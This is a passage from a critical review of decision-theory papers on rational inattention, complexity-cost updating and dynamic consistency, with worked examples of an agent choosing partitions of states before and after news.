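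*Conservative Updating* weakens dynamic consistency for almost the opposite kind of agent, one who plans to act on news but then reacts too little. The weaker condition requires her to follow her plan only when she would have preferred the act with or without the news.

The definition of "as simple as possible" has a technical problem. Gu and Chan define the simplest act as one whose partition is coarser than that of every other act that sorts E in the same way. Suppose there are three states, E contains the first two, and g pays different amounts in them. The third state can be grouped with either one, and neither resulting partition is coarser than the other, so no simplest act exists and the axiom doesn't apply. The same happens whenever g varies inside E and E leaves out at least one state. Someone whose complexity costs vanished after any such news would satisfy all the axioms as printed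 but wouldn't follow the updating rule. The axiom would work as intended if the simplest act were defined as the one with the lowest complexity cost. The observer could identify that act from choices made before the news.

### Choosing a second partition

Gu and Chan then turn to inattention. The agent in the model of Ellis chooses a partition and learns which group contains the true state. In Gu and Chan's procedure, an event occurs that the agent can't take in exactly:

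1. She chooses a partition as in Ellis's model.
2. The event occurs. She keeps every group that overlaps it and discards the rest.
3. She chooses a new partition of the states she has kept, with costs that follow the minimal updating rule.
4. She repeats the second and third steps until she can discard nothing more, and then acts.

Suppose there are six equally likely states. The agent can distinguish at most three groups of states, and doing so is free. She can take a sure payment of 4 or make one bet. A bet on {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6} pays 6 if it is right, and a bet on {1}, {2,3} or {4} pays 7. Losing bets pay nothing.

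Her best first partition is {12|34|56}, from which she expects to earn 6. The event is {2,3}. It overlaps the first two groups, so she keeps states 1 to 4 and discards 5 and 6. If she had to act now, no bet would be worth more than 3.5 to her, so she would take the sure 4. But she has only four states left to divide into three groups. She chooses {1|23|4}, from which she expects to earn 7. Only the middle group overlaps the event, so she discards 1 and 4, bets on {2,3} and wins.

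Gu and Chan's only result about the procedure is that, for some menu, event and prior, the agent ends up with fewer possible states than she had after the first partition. In their proof, they give two partitions and say she "might" choose the second, but they don't give payoffs that would make her do so, as the bets above do. The result doesn't show how often a second look helps or that it leads to a better decision.

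An earlier version by Gu (2023), in *Essays in Decision Theory*, also claims that a second look can never help with three or fewer states. The 2024 paper omits this claim, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose the agent can divide the states into two groups for free, and the bets pay 1 on state 1, 1 on state 2, 3 on state 3 and 0.8 on {1,2}. If the states are equally likely, she first separates {1,2} from 3. If the true state is 2, she learns that it is 1 or 2. She then separates these two states, because betting on the exact state pays 1 instead of 0.8, and rules out state 1.

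### Does she already know the event?

The agent can choose her second partition without knowing the event. In the six-state example, she picks {1|23|4} based on the payoffs and her belief that states 1 to 4 are possible. But to discard 1 and 4, she has to know that the event contains neither of them. She has no reason to discard anything unless she can check this, and if she can check it for any group of states, she can check the states one at a time and work out the whole event.

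The most sensible interpretation is that she has a written report that she can reread but can sort into only a few categories per reading, and that she uses better categories the second time. A careful reader would also learn from the report's overlap with both {1,2} and {3,4}, but this would require beliefs about which reports could arrive in each state. The model has no such beliefs, so she keeps her prior odds among the states that remain.

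The agent can also win less than she expects. She chooses her first partition expecting to win 6, because the objective Gu and Chan take from Ellis assumes she will learn which group contains the true state. In state 2, Ellis's agent would learn {1,2} and win 6, but the procedure leaves Gu and Chan's agent with states 1 to 4 and a best payoff of 4. She also doesn't foresee getting a second look, and an agent who did might choose a different first partition.

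The updating rule for costs can also give the wrong prediction. For the driver, a call about the detours costs 1, and the bridge is closed on 20% of days. Under the rule, news that the bridge is closed raises the cost of separating the two detours to 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. A call saves her only 3.75 on average, half the cost of a wrong turn, so the rule implies that she guesses, when in fact she calls because the price is still 1.

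Dividing by the probability of E is reasonable for complexity costs. Before the news, the agent would bear the cost of a complicated plan for certain but gain from it only if E occurs. The division makes her later ranking reflect the same trade-off. But it removes the saving from waiting, which is the driver's main reason for redirecting her attention. The rule doesn't fit mutual information either. If four states are equally likely and she learns that the true one is 1 or 2, telling them apart takes one bit, but the rule puts the cost at 1.62 bits.

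### Consistency with a hidden state

Dillenberger and colleagues don't need to weaken dynamic consistency. Their formula implies that the agent is consistent once the observer accounts for the agent's menu, the last state and her hidden information state, such as how tired she is. An observer who left out her fatigue might think she had changed her mind when she was following a plan that allowed for being tired.

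Menus also cast a different light on the investor who rejects (2, 3, 2). Suppose two groups cost her ½, and she will soon hear whether the second state is true. She has three options:

- Staying safe is worth 2.
- Committing now to switch investments only in the second state is worth 7/3 − 1/2 = 11/6.
- Keeping both investments available until she hears the news is worth 7/3, because by then the choice is simple if the second state is true. If it isn't, she stays safe.

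The agent plans to wait and then follows that plan. Gu and Chan's version of dynamic consistency compares only the first two options, so it counts her refusal to commit now as a plan not to switch later. An observer who offered her all three options would see that she had not changed her mind.

### What a full axiom system would have to specify

A complete axiom system needs richer data. Ellis records choices for each menu and each true state, and Gu and Chan record them for each menu and each event. An agent who hears that the state is 2 or 3 and then investigates further may act differently depending on which is true, so the observer needs her choices for every menu, every event and every state in that event. Choices among menus before the news would show what she would give up to be able to wait.

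An experimenter could control the news people receive. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) combines an experiment with a model in which people acquire less information, or the same amount, when an outside signal is more precise. To test axioms about redirected attention, the experimenter would also have to let people choose what to study after seeing the signal, and record their choices separately for each message.

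The axioms would also depend on timing, so the system has to specify whether the agent expects the news, whether it arrives before or after her first signal, whether she remembers that signal, and when she learns the true state. In the work of Dillenberger and colleagues, she learns the true state every period. If she doesn't, the theory has to allow for acts that she values for what they reveal.

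The observer should be able to recover the cost of the second look from choices made after the news, using sure payments as before. Comparing costs before and after the news would test any proposed updating rule. With mutual information, the cost of the second look depends only on what it adds to the agent's knowledge. But fatigue could raise this cost and expertise could lower it, so the rule may have to depend on what she studied first.

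The last decision is which consistency requirement to weaken. The same conflict arises in the theory of ambiguity, where people don't know the probabilities and care that they don't. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) describes four responses. Its own rule keeps consequentialism and relaxes dynamic consistency, while Hanany and Klibanoff do the reverse. Epstein and Schneider restrict beliefs so that the two requirements don't conflict. Li, and Gul and Pesendorfer, keep both requirements but drop the assumption that an agent values a problem in several stages as if it had only one.

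Modeling an agent who takes in news imperfectly requires a weaker form of consequentialism. After the first step of the six-state example, the agent still thinks state 1 is possible, so she cares about payoffs there even though the event rules it out. The procedure therefore violates an axiom that Gu and Chan keep for complexity costs. Ellis shows that consequentialism is what distinguishes a fully attentive agent from an optimally inattentive one. *Inertial Updating* (2023) replaces it with *partial consequentialism*, which requires only that the agent give more weight to the event than before. This could be a starting point, though it concerns how people change their beliefs and not how they choose what to study.

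The driver hears clearly that the bridge is closed, and only what she learns next takes effort. Consequentialism about the news fits her, since she no longer cares what would have happened if the bridge had been open. She also follows her plan. The assumption to drop in her case is that committing to a route in advance is as good as waiting for the news and then deciding whether to make the second call.
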